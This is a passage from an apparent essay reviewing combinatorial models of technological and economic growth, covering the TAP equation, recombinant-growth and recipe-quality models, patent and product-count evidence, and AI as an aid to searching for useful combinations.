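Steel and colleagues prove that when goods can also disappear, the process is certain either to explode or to die out, and that the average time until it does so is finite. However many goods there are, there is some chance that a run of losses will remove them all. Once there are enough goods, there is also some chance that the process will explode within the next unit of time, so over unlimited time one or the other must happen.

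With a loss rate of 0.01, seven of ten simulated runs exploded and three died out. Either outcome was possible at first because a run with ten goods gains about 0.105 per unit of time and loses 0.1. At 100 goods the gain is 1.7 and the loss is 1, and runs that got that far exploded soon afterwards. Halving the loss rate would have made the chance of extinction at most about 1 in 1,000. The theorem also means that the model has no lasting steady state, so it can represent a society that makes the same few hundred tools for ten thousand years only as a slow start or a slow decline.

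### Exponential growth as a prelude

In the versions so far, the number of goods barely changes until shortly before the explosion. Cortês and colleagues also study a two-scale variant, in which people mostly improve single goods and only rarely combine them:

Mₜ₊₁ = (1 − μ + α₁)·Mₜ + α·(2^Mₜ − Mₜ − 1)

They set α₁ to 0.01, α to one in a million and μ to zero. Improvement makes the number of goods grow by 1 per cent a step. Combination overtakes improvement at about 17 goods, around step 210, and the number of goods then explodes.

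The growth rate gives almost no warning of the blow-up. About 50 steps beforehand, with ten goods, it is 1.01 per cent a step instead of 1.00. About 20 steps beforehand, with 14 goods, it is only 1.12 per cent, and noise in real data would hide the difference.

Cortês and colleagues conclude that nobody could predict the date of a blow-up until it had begun. This makes the variant very hard to test. It predicts steady growth before an explosion, but an economy with no explosion ahead would look the same, so a century of steady growth can't count as evidence for the variant.

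### The equation and autocatalytic sets

Hordijk and Kauffman, joined by Koppl for the published version of their paper, simulated economies in which goods can serve as tools for making other goods. Autocatalytic sets went from being absent to appearing in almost all of these economies as the probability that a good serves as a tool in making another rose from 0.003 to 0.006.

*Autocatalytic Sets Arising in a Combinatorial Model of Chemical Evolution* (Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman, 2022) proves more generally that, if this probability stays fixed above zero, the chance that the entire network is autocatalytic approaches certainty as the number of items grows. For an even chance, each item has to help make about ln M + 0.37 others, where M is the number of items. That is 7.3 with 1,000 items, 14.2 with a million and 21.1 with a billion. The paper is about molecules, but the mathematics is the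 same for goods.

This partly answers Lifson's objection to fixed probabilities. The average good still has to gain uses as the economy grows, but only two or three for every tenfold increase in variety, far fewer than a fixed probability implies.

Another result fits less well with Kauffman's theory of development, in which poor countries are stuck in small, closed sets of technologies. In one run, Hordijk and Kauffman did not let raw goods serve as tools, and searched an autocatalytic set of 1,101 production processes for smaller sets that could sustain themselves. The hundred they found had about 360 to 470 processes each, and any two shared about 80 per cent of their processes. That economy seems to have had one large core and no small self-sustaining sets to get stuck in, though this is only one run.

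### Who tries all the combinations?

The equation assumes that the success rate of combinations stays the same however many there are. If goods combine only in pairs, the blow-up disappears when the success rate falls at least in inverse proportion to the number of goods. If it falls exactly in inverse proportion, doubling the goods quadruples the pairs but halves the success rate, so the number of new goods doubles and growth is exponential. If it falls faster, percentage growth slows. If goods can combine in sets of any size, the success rate would have to fall by about half with each new good to prevent the blow-up.

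A fixed success rate also implies that people can try any number of combinations per step. A hundred goods form about 10^30 combinations. Eight billion people, each trying one per second, would need about five trillion years to try them all. If people can try only a fixed number of combinations per step, the equation adds at most a fixed number of goods per step, and growth is linear. Cortês and colleagues mention a version in which the number of inventors limits how many combinations are tried, but leave it for later work. Economists had already modelled such a limit in the 1990s.

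### Trying the same combination twice

The equation also counts some combinations repeatedly. In the simplest case, A and B make AB in the first step. In the second step, the equation counts that pair again and adds another new good. Cortês and colleagues corrected this for α = 1 by counting each combination only once. The corrected sequence, 2, 3, 6, 59, 6 × 10^17, is almost as explosive as the original, 2, 3, 7, 127, 10^38.

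Villani and Serra (2023), in *Super-Exponential Growth in Models of a Binary String World*, studied the problem by simulation. They represent goods as strings written with only two different letters, and make new strings by cutting one string in two or joining two together. The program counts a string only when it first appears. Growth remained superexponential, probably because the number of possible strings doubles with each extra letter, so joining long strings seldom reproduces an old one. In another version, each operation used up the strings it cut or joined, and the number of strings levelled off.

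Both tests deal with repeated successes. Repeated failures matter more when the success rate is low. With two goods and α = 0.01, people have only one combination to try, and the equation gives it a fresh 1 per cent chance at every step until it works. But whether a rope and a wheel make a tackle is a fact about ropes and wheels, and trying again may not change it. If each combination gets only one chance, the expected number of goods follows

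Mₜ₊₁ = M₀ + α·(2^Mₜ − Mₜ − 1)

With α = 0.01, an economy that starts with five goods stalls at about 5.3 on average, while one that starts with six explodes within about a dozen steps. Kauffman's diversity threshold reappears for the same reason as in the 2005 model, where people try each pair only once. Without losses, the explosion is inevitable only if people keep retrying failed combinations and these keep the same chance of success. Some failed combinations do succeed later, when people have better materials or a new use in mind, but it is less plausible that all of them have the same chance every time.

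### Ageing inventions

Inventors today rarely use obsolete technologies, such as buggy whips, in new combinations. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, asked whether this obsolescence prevents a blow-up. They assume that each new invention combines k earlier ones, and measure an invention's age by the number of inventions made since.

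In their first model, the chance that inventors use an old invention falls as a power of its age, age^(−γ). The number of inventions N then follows

dN/dt ∝ N^((1−γ)k)

This is the simple growth equation with p = (1 − γ)k, so N becomes infinite at a finite date only if k is greater than 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.5, growth is exactly exponential when inventions combine pairs (k = 2), and N becomes infinite at a finite date when they combine triples (k = 3). If γ is 0.7, percentage growth slows even with triples. The more ingredients an invention needs, the faster ageing has to be to keep N finite.

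In the second model, an invention's chance of being used falls exponentially with its age, and growth does not blow up for any k. The number of inventions still in use approaches a ceiling of about 1/γ. Older ones fall out of use, into what Solé and colleagues call a black hole, and growth becomes linear.

In an example of this second model, growth eventually settles at about 200,000 inventions per unit of time, but the curve at first closely follows one that reaches infinity at time 250. At time 213, the oldest invention is still more than 90 per cent as likely to enter a combination as the newest. Anyone fitting a curve at that point would have good reason to predict a singularity.

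This result depends on measuring an invention's age by the number of inventions that came after it. If inventions instead lose a fixed percentage of their usefulness each year, the stock in use can still explode, because the faster new inventions arrive, the more fresh ones there are to combine. Like the loss rate μ, ageing by the calendar creates a threshold but doesn't remove the blow-up. It is also unclear whether exponential ageing is realistic. The wheel, the screw and the transistor are old by either measure, but engineers still put them into new products, which fits the slower power law better.

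### Limits on the total

The most direct way to remove the blow-up is to assume a maximum. Andrecut (2023), in *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, treats x as the number of items divided by the largest number the world can hold, and writes

dx/dt = a·x·(1 − x)·[(1 + αx)ⁿ − 1]

Here a sets the speed of growth and n is the largest number of items in a combination. While x is small, the term in square brackets is close to nαx, so growth is proportional to x², as it is with pairs. As x approaches 1, the factor (1 − x) slows growth to a stop. The curve rises slowly at first, then suddenly, and then levels off.

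Andrecut then adds a renewable resource that production uses up. The outcome depends on how fast the resource renews. At a rate of 0.2, the number of items surges and stays high. At 0.1, it rises and falls repeatedly because each surge depletes the resource. At 0.075, production collapses after a short burst.

In these equations, a limit can turn an explosion into a plateau, a cycle or a collapse. But Andrecut assumes the limit and does not derive it from anything about technology. The limit has almost no effect while x is small, so no one can tell from early data how far away it is.

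### Steps of time and new ingredients

Bellina and colleagues point out that the TAP equation never reaches infinity if time moves in steps, because each step adds a finite number of goods. The singularity appears only when they shrink the steps to nothing. For a constant success rate, this gives approximately

dM/dt = ν·α·2^M

where ν converts steps into units of time. The number of goods then becomes infinite after 2^(−M₀)/(ν·α·ln 2) units, or about 1.44 times the initial wait for one new good.

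A model with discrete time steps continues past that point, and its values stay finite, but they can still jump from 127 to 10^38 in one step. A minimum time for making and testing a good would limit the number of rounds of invention in a year, but not the number of goods each round could add.

A more important change is to stop new products from becoming ingredients. Bellina and colleagues do this in their model of US patents, which treats each patent as a combination of the codes that examiners assign to it for the technologies it uses. The number of patents added with each new code is approximately proportional to (1 + α)^C, where C is the number of codes. If codes accumulate at a steady rate, patents grow exponentially and do not reach infinity in a finite time. With ten new codes a year and α = 0.01, for instance, they would grow by about 10 per cent a year.

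The number of possible combinations explodes in this model too, but a new patent does not add to the stock of codes. The blow-up occurs only if enough inventions become parts of later ones, as the transistor did. If most inventions are end products, like the hula hoop, counting every new good as an ingredient greatly overstates how explosive growth is.

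## Why more possible combinations need not mean faster growth

In the TAP equation, every possible combination is tried, and each success counts as one more good. To estimate economic progress, we also need to know how much it costs to test a combination and how much better the successful ones are than what people already use. Economists have built a group of models around each question. In both groups, the number of possible combinations can explode while output growth stays steady or even slows.

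### When testing is the bottleneck

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates existing plants to get better varieties. Researchers pair old ideas, and a pair that works becomes a new idea that can be paired again. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article from the site New Things Under the Sun, recounts Weitzman's example of Edison, who tried thousands of materials as the filament of his light bulb. The finished bulb could then become part of a desk lamp or a headlight.

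The article illustrates the process with 100 ideas, of which 1 per cent of pairs work. In each round researchers test every pair that nobody has tried before. Rounding down to whole ideas gives these figures:

| Round | Ideas | Untested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 |

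Suppose each test costs $1 million. The output of the United States in 2020 was about $21 trillion, so the fifth round would take 7.5 per cent of a year's output and the sixth more than seven years' output. A shortage of ideas to combine therefore limits progress until the sixth round, when a shortage of money for tests becomes the limit.

Growth then depends on how much each idea adds to the testing budget. If output is $20 million a year per idea and the country spends a tenth of it on tests, it can run two tests a year for each existing idea. These yield 0.02 new ideas, so the stock of ideas grows by 2 per cent a year. Doubling the share of output spent on testing would double the growth rate, but having twice as many untested pairs would not change it. Weitzman therefore concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, not their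 ability to generate them.

The steady rate depends on the success rate, the cost of a test and the output per idea staying constant, and there is no obvious reason why they should. In Weitzman's analysis, growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine as they get more complicated, and the model can reach infinity in a finite time if they become easier to combine. The model still has a parameter threshold, but it now concerns the cost of turning combinations into working ideas.

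In *Towards endogenous recombinant growth*, Tsur and Zemel add optimal choices of research spending and saving to Weitzman's model. They found that sustained growth also requires a minimum initial endowment, and that some economies stagnate. This minimum resembles Kauffman's diversity threshold, except that the endowment includes capital as well as knowledge.

### When only the best idea counts

In Weitzman's model, ideas either work or fail. In the second group of models, ideas differ in quality and producers use only the best one found so far. The light bulb, for example, was valuable because it was better than the candle, and having two sources of light instead of one mattered much less.

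Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used a model to explain why research employment in the United States grew sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In the model, researchers draw techniques at random from a fixed distribution of quality. Each improvement raises the standard that the next must beat, so it takes more and more draws to find an improvement.

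Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, adds combinations to this model. With M ingredients there are 2^M possible recipes, much as in the TAP equation. Most are bound to be bad. When Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. Jones therefore gives each recipe a quality drawn at random, independently of the others, and asks how good the best one will be.

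Let T(x) be the probability that a single recipe is better than x. The probability that none of N recipes is better than x is (1 − T(x))^N, which is close to e^(−N·T(x)) when N is large and T(x) is small. The best recipe is therefore likely to be near the quality at which N·T(x) = 1, where we would expect to find just one recipe that good. If the distribution has an exponential tail, T(x) = e^(−x), and solving for x gives

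quality of the best recipe ≈ ln N = M·ln 2 ≈ 0.69M

Ten ingredients form 1,024 recipes, the best of which has a quality of about 7. Twenty ingredients form about a million recipes, but the best is only twice as good. With 100 ingredients there are about 10^30 recipes, and the best has a quality of about 69.

The results are very different for distributions with other tails. The table applies the same rule to five distributions. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model human lifespans, has an extremely thin tail. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of quality follows a normal curve. In the power law used here, the probability of exceeding x is 1/x².

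| Tail | 10 ingredients | 20 ingredients | 100 ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 11.5 |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.9 | 69.3 |
| Lognormal | 22 | 117 | 97,000 |
| Power law | 32 | 1,024 | 10^15 |

Suppose the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year. With an exponential tail, productivity eventually grows by 2 per cent a year too, and with a normal tail by 1 per cent. With a Gompertz tail, productivity rises by a fixed amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. With a lognormal tail, the growth rate rises, roughly doubling each time the number of ingredients quadruples. With a power-law tail, the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. Growth in these last two cases is superexponential, but productivity doesn't become infinite in finite time.

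In Jones's model, the number of ingredients grows exponentially because the population grows exponentially, and the number of researchers grows with it. If a constant number of researchers each added a fixed number of ingredients a year, an exponential tail would give the same absolute improvement every year, so the percentage growth rate would fall. Even when the number of possible recipes grows very rapidly, steady percentage growth may therefore require a growing number of researchers.

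Theory gives little basis for choosing between these tails. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* defends the normal curve by suggesting that a technology's quality is something like an average of the effects of its many parts, and averages tend to follow a normal curve. That is reasonable if the effects are additive, but if they multiply, so that a better engine raises the value of a better wing by some percentage, the same argument leads to a lognormal curve and accelerating growth.

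### Evidence about the tail

The shape of the upper tail of the distribution of recipe quality determines whether a combinatorial explosion of recipes produces accelerating, steady or fading growth, and nobody has measured it directly. A sample of a million inventions can show how good a one-in-a-million invention is, but 100 ingredients can be combined in about 10^30 ways, so growth depends on how good a one-in-10^30 recipe is.

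We can't infer the shape of the tail from productivity growth alone either, because different tails can produce the same growth if the number of draws differs. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), an earlier version of Kortum's model, derived a power-law tail from the steadiness of productivity growth and patenting, with a number of draws that grows exponentially. Jones gets steady growth from a thin tail because his number of recipes grows much faster than exponentially. To infer the tail from growth, we need independent evidence of the number of draws.

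Patent counts may help show whether the number of ideas drawn, N, grows exponentially or faster. Suppose that inventors patent every idea that beats all previous ones. After N draws, the chance that the next idea is the best so far is about 1/N, whatever the shape of the tail of the distribution of idea quality. The number of patents per year is therefore about the yearly addition to N divided by N, which is N's growth rate. If N grows exponentially, the flow of patents is constant. If N is 2^M and M grows exponentially, the flow of patents grows exponentially.

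Kortum had reason to think the flow of patents was constant, since American inventors received about 40,000 US patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019, the annual total for all inventors had reached 390,000, including 186,000 for Americans. Jones thinks patents to foreigners should count too, because a country can use ideas invented elsewhere. He calculates that in Kortum's model the increase in patenting would have made growth eight times as fast. Since that did not happen, he concludes that thin tails fit the evidence better.

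The evidence slightly favours Jones. Changes in American patent law may have altered what a patent represents, so Jones uses a count of breakthrough patents, which other researchers had identified by comparing each patent's text with those of earlier and later patents. The number rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980, and more than twentyfold over the whole century. But it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980, and Kortum's model fits that period about as well.

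Patent data also can't rule out the lognormal tail. Jones shows that this tail produces steady growth if N rises as exp((gt)²), where t is time and g is a constant. That is faster than exponential growth but slower than 2^M. The flow of patents is then 2g²t, which rises linearly. The breakthrough patent series is so uneven that a linear rise would be difficult to distinguish from an exponential one.

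Thin tails are hard to reconcile with evidence from firms. With an exponential tail, the expected gap between the best recipe and the second best is always 1 on the scale of the table. That is 14 per cent of the best recipe's quality when there are ten ingredients, but only 1.4 per cent when there are 100. Differences in productivity should therefore shrink over time, along with a leading firm's profit margins and its incentive to do research. Jones accepts that this doesn't match the facts. *Economic Growth and the Rise of Large Firms* (2026) finds that the upper tail of firm sizes gets thicker as economies develop, which also conflicts with thin tails if firms grow large by being more productive. Jones concludes that economists need another explanation of why firms differ, and he may be right, but thick tails would explain the differences without any further assumption.

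A falling success rate is compatible with these models. In *Displacing Science*, Li, Lin and Wu (2024) found a persistent decline in the likelihood that a new scientific idea becomes a breakthrough. They see this as a challenge to recombinant growth theory, which they say predicted an accelerating supply of new ideas. But Weitzman expected the cost of processing ideas to limit growth, and in Kortum's and Jones's models the chance that a new idea beats the best existing one falls as 1/N. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to a research agenda that rewards recombining ideas over displacing them, but the ordinary difficulty of beating the best existing idea could also explain it.

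Even the basic claim that recombination drives progress has had little direct testing. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) calls the empirical support limited and in many cases inconclusive. Some of the clearest measurements come from *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025), which breaks anti-allergy drugs down into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that give a molecule its chemical properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79 per cent combined known groups in new ways and 13 per cent contained a new group. The share with new groups fell over time, but among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with new groups drew larger stock-market responses and more citations.

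Teng also fitted a growth model to these data. Without recombination, growth in the model falls by 80 per cent in the short run and eventually stops. It stops largely because Teng assumes that firms looking for new groups increasingly find ones that already exist. The drug data make it hard to dismiss recombination as a mere metaphor, but they don't show whether the best untried molecules are slightly or vastly better than today's drugs.

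### Finding good recipes without testing them all

Jones's result also requires somebody to evaluate all 2^M recipes. If every evaluation costs money, as in Weitzman's model, the number of evaluations can grow only as fast as the research budget. If that budget grows exponentially and the distribution of recipe quality has an exponential tail, the best recipe improves by a fixed amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls. Growth therefore slows when Weitzman's costs are combined with Jones's thin tails, although either alone allows steady growth.

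Jones replies that researchers can reject unpromising combinations, such as chicken ice cream, without testing them. Only the promising ones take time, and in the simplest version of his model, their number grows in proportion to the number of researchers. He notes that chess grandmasters often find the best move among an enormous number of possible lines of play, and he quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations never occur to an inventor.

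But a grandmaster can ignore most moves because positions resemble one another, so experience with one helps in judging the next. In Jones's model the qualities of any two recipes are independent, so knowing that chicken ice cream fails doesn't help predict whether beef ice cream will. Jones expects his results to hold if closely related recipes have similar qualities, provided that the similarity fades quickly as recipes become less closely related. Skipping nearly all of 10^30 recipes probably requires more similarity than that, and it isn't clear that the mathematics of the best draw would still apply.

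In 2006 Arthur and Wolfgang Polak published a simulation in which the search could build on circuits it had already found. The computer started with only the NAND gate, a logic circuit that outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and wired circuits together at random. When a new circuit performed a function on a list of needs, such as comparing two numbers, the computer kept it as a component for later circuits. After about a quarter of a million steps it had built an 8-bit adder, which adds two eight-digit binary numbers.

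Pure chance would almost certainly not have produced an adder of this kind, which has 16 inputs and 9 outputs. A circuit with that many inputs and outputs can behave in 2^(9 × 2^16), or about 10^177,554, different ways. The computer succeeded because simple circuits that were useful in themselves were also parts of complicated ones. When Arthur and Polak removed the simpler needs from the list, the complicated circuits did not appear.

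Progress in such a world depends less on the total number of combinations than on whether there is a path of useful intermediate steps. Arthur compares this to radar, which engineers could not have built without radio. An invention whose intermediate steps nobody wants could remain unbuilt however many components exist. The simulation doesn't show how common useful paths are in the real economy, because Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs themselves.

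### AI as a search aid

The economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl modelled a less capable searcher than Jones's. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes their 2018 model, in which each research team combines ideas from the part of human knowledge it has access to. At first, more possible combinations lead to more discoveries. As the possibilities multiply, the team gets worse at sorting through them, until further combinations add nothing and technological progress slows, though it never stops.

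AI could help such a team by predicting which combinations are worth testing and by finding relevant knowledge the team didn't know about. Agrawal and his co-authors doubt that such predictions can keep up with the number of combinations forever. Even a hundred ideas form far too many combinations to try, and the US patent office's detailed classification has more than 150,000 categories.

The arithmetic supports them for exhaustive search. A machine that evaluates a trillion times as many recipes can cover only about 40 more ingredients, because 2^40 is roughly a trillion. How much the extra search improves the best recipe again depends on the tail. Starting from the best of 10^30 recipes, a trillion times as many draws would improve the best by about 19 per cent with a normal tail, 40 per cent with an exponential one, and a millionfold with the power law from the table.

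An AI system that learns which kinds of combination succeed would not have to examine most of them. How much it can find depends on how much structure there is to learn. The number of possible combinations therefore doesn't limit what AI can find, although it does rule out brute-force search.

### Near and distant ideas

Easier search may also change what researchers look for. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how different the ideas they combine are. In the model, combinations of distant ideas succeed less often than combinations of similar ones, but add more to knowledge when they do. A successful firm has a monopoly until another innovator displaces it.

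When AI performs a larger share of research tasks, every combination becomes easier, especially combinations of distant ideas, which encourages firms to try more distant ones. But a distant success also opens up more opportunities for later researchers, which attracts rivals and shortens the winner's monopoly. AI increases this threat by making rivals faster and research cheaper. Firms choose more similar ideas when the increased threat outweighs AI's extra help with distant ones. If distant successes opened up no more opportunities than near ones, automation would never lead firms to combine more similar ideas.

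The growth rate of knowledge equals the number of discoveries a year multiplied by the average gain from each, measured in logarithms, so growth can rise even as distance falls. In the main simulation, distance peaks when AI does about 80 per cent of research tasks, but growth keeps rising after that because discoveries become more frequent. Bazzichi and colleagues then try a case in which gains rise more steeply with distance, distant successes open up more opportunities, and extra firms get in one another's way less. Distance now peaks at about 25 per cent automation and growth at about 70 per cent. Beyond 70 per cent, discoveries still become more frequent, but the average gain shrinks enough to lower the growth rate.

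These percentages are only illustrative, since the parameters behind them don't come from data on research. The mechanism also depends on inventors caring about how long their monopoly lasts. It should matter less in a university, where a scientist may be glad to open up a field for others. In the model, firms are usually too cautious because they don't profit from the later discoveries that theirs make possible. As long as a typical discovery raises knowledge by less than about 172 per cent, a slightly greater distance would speed up growth if the number of firms and the share of automated tasks stayed the same.

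Other models reverse this order. In two 2025 papers by the economist Joshua Gans, which Bazzichi and colleagues summarise, AI with limited capabilities draws scientists towards incremental work in familiar fields, and only very capable AI leads them to explore. That exploration can also slow growth, because it spreads knowledge more thinly.

The evidence on how AI affects the topics scientists study is also mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 per cent. Part of the difference in output may reflect which scientists take up AI. They also cite research on AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative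 to research on proteins with known structures. AlphaFold2 supplied missing information, whereas a tool that works best where data are plentiful gives scientists a reason to keep working in those areas.

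## What counts of goods, patents and chemical compounds show

The combinatorial models predict how the variety of goods changes over time, so the most direct test would be to count the goods that existed at many dates. Nobody seems to have done this. Kauffman and his co-authors have rough figures for the Stone Age and the present, and they test the TAP equation mainly on world output and patent citations. Other researchers have counted things that leave better records, such as patented technologies, chemical compounds and exports.

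### How many goods are there?

Kauffman's estimates of how many types of goods and services existed 50,000 years ago vary. He and his colleagues suggested 100 to 1,000 in their 2008 article. In the 2011 essay on the radio station WEKU's website, he put the number at perhaps 10,000, and elsewhere he has given a few thousand. He does not explain how he arrived at any of these figures.

His figure for today, 10 billion, comes from *The Origin of Wealth* (Beinhocker, 2006), which compares New York's economy with that of the Yanomamö, who live by hunting, gathering and gardening near the border of Brazil and Venezuela. Beinhocker counted in stock keeping units, the categories shops use to track their goods, so five types of blue jeans count as five products. He estimated that the Yanomamö have about 300 products, based on an anthropologist's account of their life, and he counted roughly 800 on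 a visit to a Maasai village in Kenya.

For New York, Beinhocker started from barcodes. An American barcode had twelve digits, ten of which identified the product, so the system could distinguish 10 billion products. He assumed half of the codes were in use, which gives 5 billion, and that products without a code roughly balanced false codes. Services made up 59 per cent of American consumption, so he divided this by 0.41 to include them and got about 12 billion.

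This is a bit like estimating a country's population from the number of possible telephone numbers. Beinhocker's cross-check doesn't help much either. He divided world output of $36.5 trillion by 10 billion products and thought the result, $3,650 per product, seemed about right. But he had no independent estimate of what the figure should be, and he was dividing world output by a product count for New York. The actual counts he mentions are far smaller. A Wal-Mart near JFK Airport stocked over 100,000 items, and the bookseller Barnes & Noble listed 8 million titles.

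Beinhocker says he meant the calculation only as an illustration and that the subject deserves serious analysis. Other writers soon dropped these caveats. A 2008 column in Scientific American reported that New Yorkers had 33 million times as many products as the Yanomamö. Kauffman and colleagues attributed the 10 billion figure to New York City alone, then used it for the global economy a few paragraphs later.

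Even these poor figures suggest that variety has grown faster in recent millennia than before. Steel and colleagues estimate that there were several hundred kinds of stone tools between 50,000 and 15,000 years ago, and perhaps thousands of kinds of tools in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago. Suppose there were 300 kinds 15,000 years ago, 3,000 kinds 5,000 years ago and 10 billion today. Variety would then have doubled about every 3,000 years in the first period and every 230 years in the second. Even if the modern figure is a thousand times too high, the second doubling time is only about 430 years.

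But we can't tell from three rough points whether growth accelerated steadily or its rate rose just once, and we can't learn anything from them about the past century. They don't help locate a diversity threshold either, because that also depends on how often goods combine successfully. Kauffman concedes in his 2011 essay that "we do not know what 'sufficiently large' is" for an economy.

### Fitting the equation to two thousand years of output

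Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, tested the TAP equation on estimates of world output from AD 1 to 2015. They needed a link between goods and output, so they took a standard production function and put the number of goods, M, where economists normally put the level of technology:

Y = M·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3)

Y is world output, K is capital and L is population. People invest a quarter of output, and 6 per cent of capital wears out each year. M grows by the TAP equation without losses, and people can modify single goods or combine up to four. The success rate for a set of i goods is P/(6i)², where P is about 0.0006. Koppl and colleagues chose the model's nine parameters so that simulated output would roughly match the historical estimates. The simulations start with either 50 or 88 goods in AD 1.

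The simulated curve has the right shape, with a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. Part of the match comes from the population figures, which Koppl and colleagues took from historical estimates instead of generating them in the model. Population rose about 43-fold over the period, while output per person rose perhaps 13-fold. Measured in logarithms, population therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the growth in total output.

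The model doesn't predict the date of the take-off either, because that date depends on how long the flat stretch lasts, which is determined by P, and nobody has measured P. If P were half as large, the flat stretch would last about twice as long.

The limit of four goods per combination also matters far more here than in the simulations of Steel and colleagues, where success rates fell steeply with each extra good. With the limit, the 50 goods of AD 1 produce 0.28 new goods in the first step, compared with about 30 million if we extend the formula for the success rate to sets of every size.

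Even with the limit, the published values don't seem to reproduce the published curve. The number of goods explodes after about 65 steps if it starts at 50, and after about 14 if it starts at 88. If each step is a year, as the rates of investment and wear suggest, this puts the Industrial Revolution in the first century AD. To delay it until modern times, P would have to be roughly 35 times smaller with 50 starting goods and nearly 200 times smaller with 88, so the printed value is probably not the one used for the graphs.

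A more basic problem is that the model predicts too few goods. When capital keeps pace with output, output per person in this model rises as M^(3/2), so a 13-fold increase requires only about 5.5 times as many goods. A world economy that started with 88 goods would have fewer than 500 today, which is fewer than Beinhocker counted in a Maasai village.

The figure of 88 goods depends on the unit of currency, because the production function has no constant to convert goods into money. If Koppl and colleagues had measured output and capital in thousands of dollars, M would have started at 0.88 for the same economy, so the 88 isn't an actual count of goods. The TAP equation needs one, since 88 goods form 2.3 million sets of four and 0.88 of a good forms none. Adding a conversion constant would solve this, and would also allow a start with thousands of goods, as Steel and colleagues' figure for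 Mesopotamia implies. But the output data would then place almost no restriction on the number of goods.

Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, makes the related objection that knowledge can raise output without adding to variety. The assembly line let Henry Ford make far more cars, all of them the same model. When Steve Jobs returned to Apple, he cut its range to four computers and the company recovered. The iPhone replaced a telephone, a music player and a camera. The iPhone example depends on what we count, since the phone can also run thousands of different apps. The assembly line is harder to dismiss, because the Industrial Revolution consisted largely of making familiar things, such as cloth, much more cheaply.

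Diamond mainly objects that the model is an exercise in curve-fitting. In their 2023 book *Explaining Technology*, Koppl and his co-authors use the same parameter values and call the good fit "strong evidence in favor of the TAP model", given how simple the assumptions are. Diamond replies that the fit is good because of those assumptions, which they chose for that purpose and not because anyone had observed them. His objection is hard to dispute, since world output follows a single hockey-stick curve, most versions of the TAP equation produce such a curve, and the adjustable parameters can move the bend to the right century. Growth models without combinations can produce the same shape.

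### An Industrial Revolution without a special cause

Koppl and colleagues call their account deflationary because it is meant to explain the Industrial Revolution without a special cause, such as Calvinism, England's political settlement of 1688 or a new respect for commerce. In their view, people have been tinkering with tools in much the same way for at least 200,000 years. They argue that progress was bound to be slow while there were few things to combine, that it was bound to become explosive eventually, and that this happened in England largely by accident.

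Regardless of how well the model fits output, an unchanging process can produce a very long stagnation and then a sudden take-off, so the suddenness of the Industrial Revolution is not in itself evidence that something important had changed shortly before. Historians who look for a cause in eighteenth-century England need other evidence that it mattered. The model can also apply to people without markets, patents or research laboratories, which is an advantage over the many growth models that assume some of these.

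Something important may still have changed. Koppl and colleagues discuss rulers who seize the gains from invention, and retell a Roman story in which an artisan shows the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass. The emperor has him killed, fearing that the new material will make gold worthless. They say such behaviour lowers P but can't prevent the take-off, since even a very low P eventually produces one.

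Diamond answers that sufficiently bad institutions could reduce P to zero, and that the theory can't explain why England came first. The model supports his view that institutions are important. The wait is roughly inversely proportional to P, so a society that discourages half of its successful inventions could take off two thousand years later than one that does not. Laws and customs would therefore greatly influence when and where an industrial revolution happens. The model implies that they matter little to whether one eventually happens, but only if it leaves out losses, which can lead to extinction instead.

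### Families of patents

*Explaining Technology* also tests the model on US patents filed between 1835 and 2010. A patent's descendants are the later patents that cite it, the patents that cite those, and so on. The number of descendants per patent follows a power law. In the model, a good's descendants are the later goods that people make from it, and the simulated numbers closely match the patent data.

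This test depends less on the output data than anything else in the book, but it is still weak. Steel and colleagues also found a power law in their simulations, with a slope of about −1.2, and the slope shifts when the parameters change. The match therefore shows only that the model can reproduce this common pattern for some choice of parameters. A distribution of descendants also doesn't show whether the total number of patents is accelerating.

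Diamond adds that citations are an imperfect record of which earlier inventions a new one builds on. Patent examiners rather than inventors supply about 40 per cent of them, and experienced examiners add fewer than new ones. Changes in the law and in search technology also affect how many earlier patents an application cites.

The book's remaining claim is that goods become more complex, meaning that they have more parts. It offers no systematic test, citing a lack of data. Diamond gives counter-examples, such as electric cars, which have fewer moving parts than petrol cars, and single chips that replaced several components of a personal computer. The chip is a doubtful case, because it contains an enormous number of transistors. Diamond also objects that a good in the model can never have more than four components, while even a pencil has wood, paint, graphite, a brass ring and an eraser.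 This seems to go too far, because the limit applies to one act of combination, and a component can itself be a combination, as an aeroplane's engine is.

### American patents since 1790

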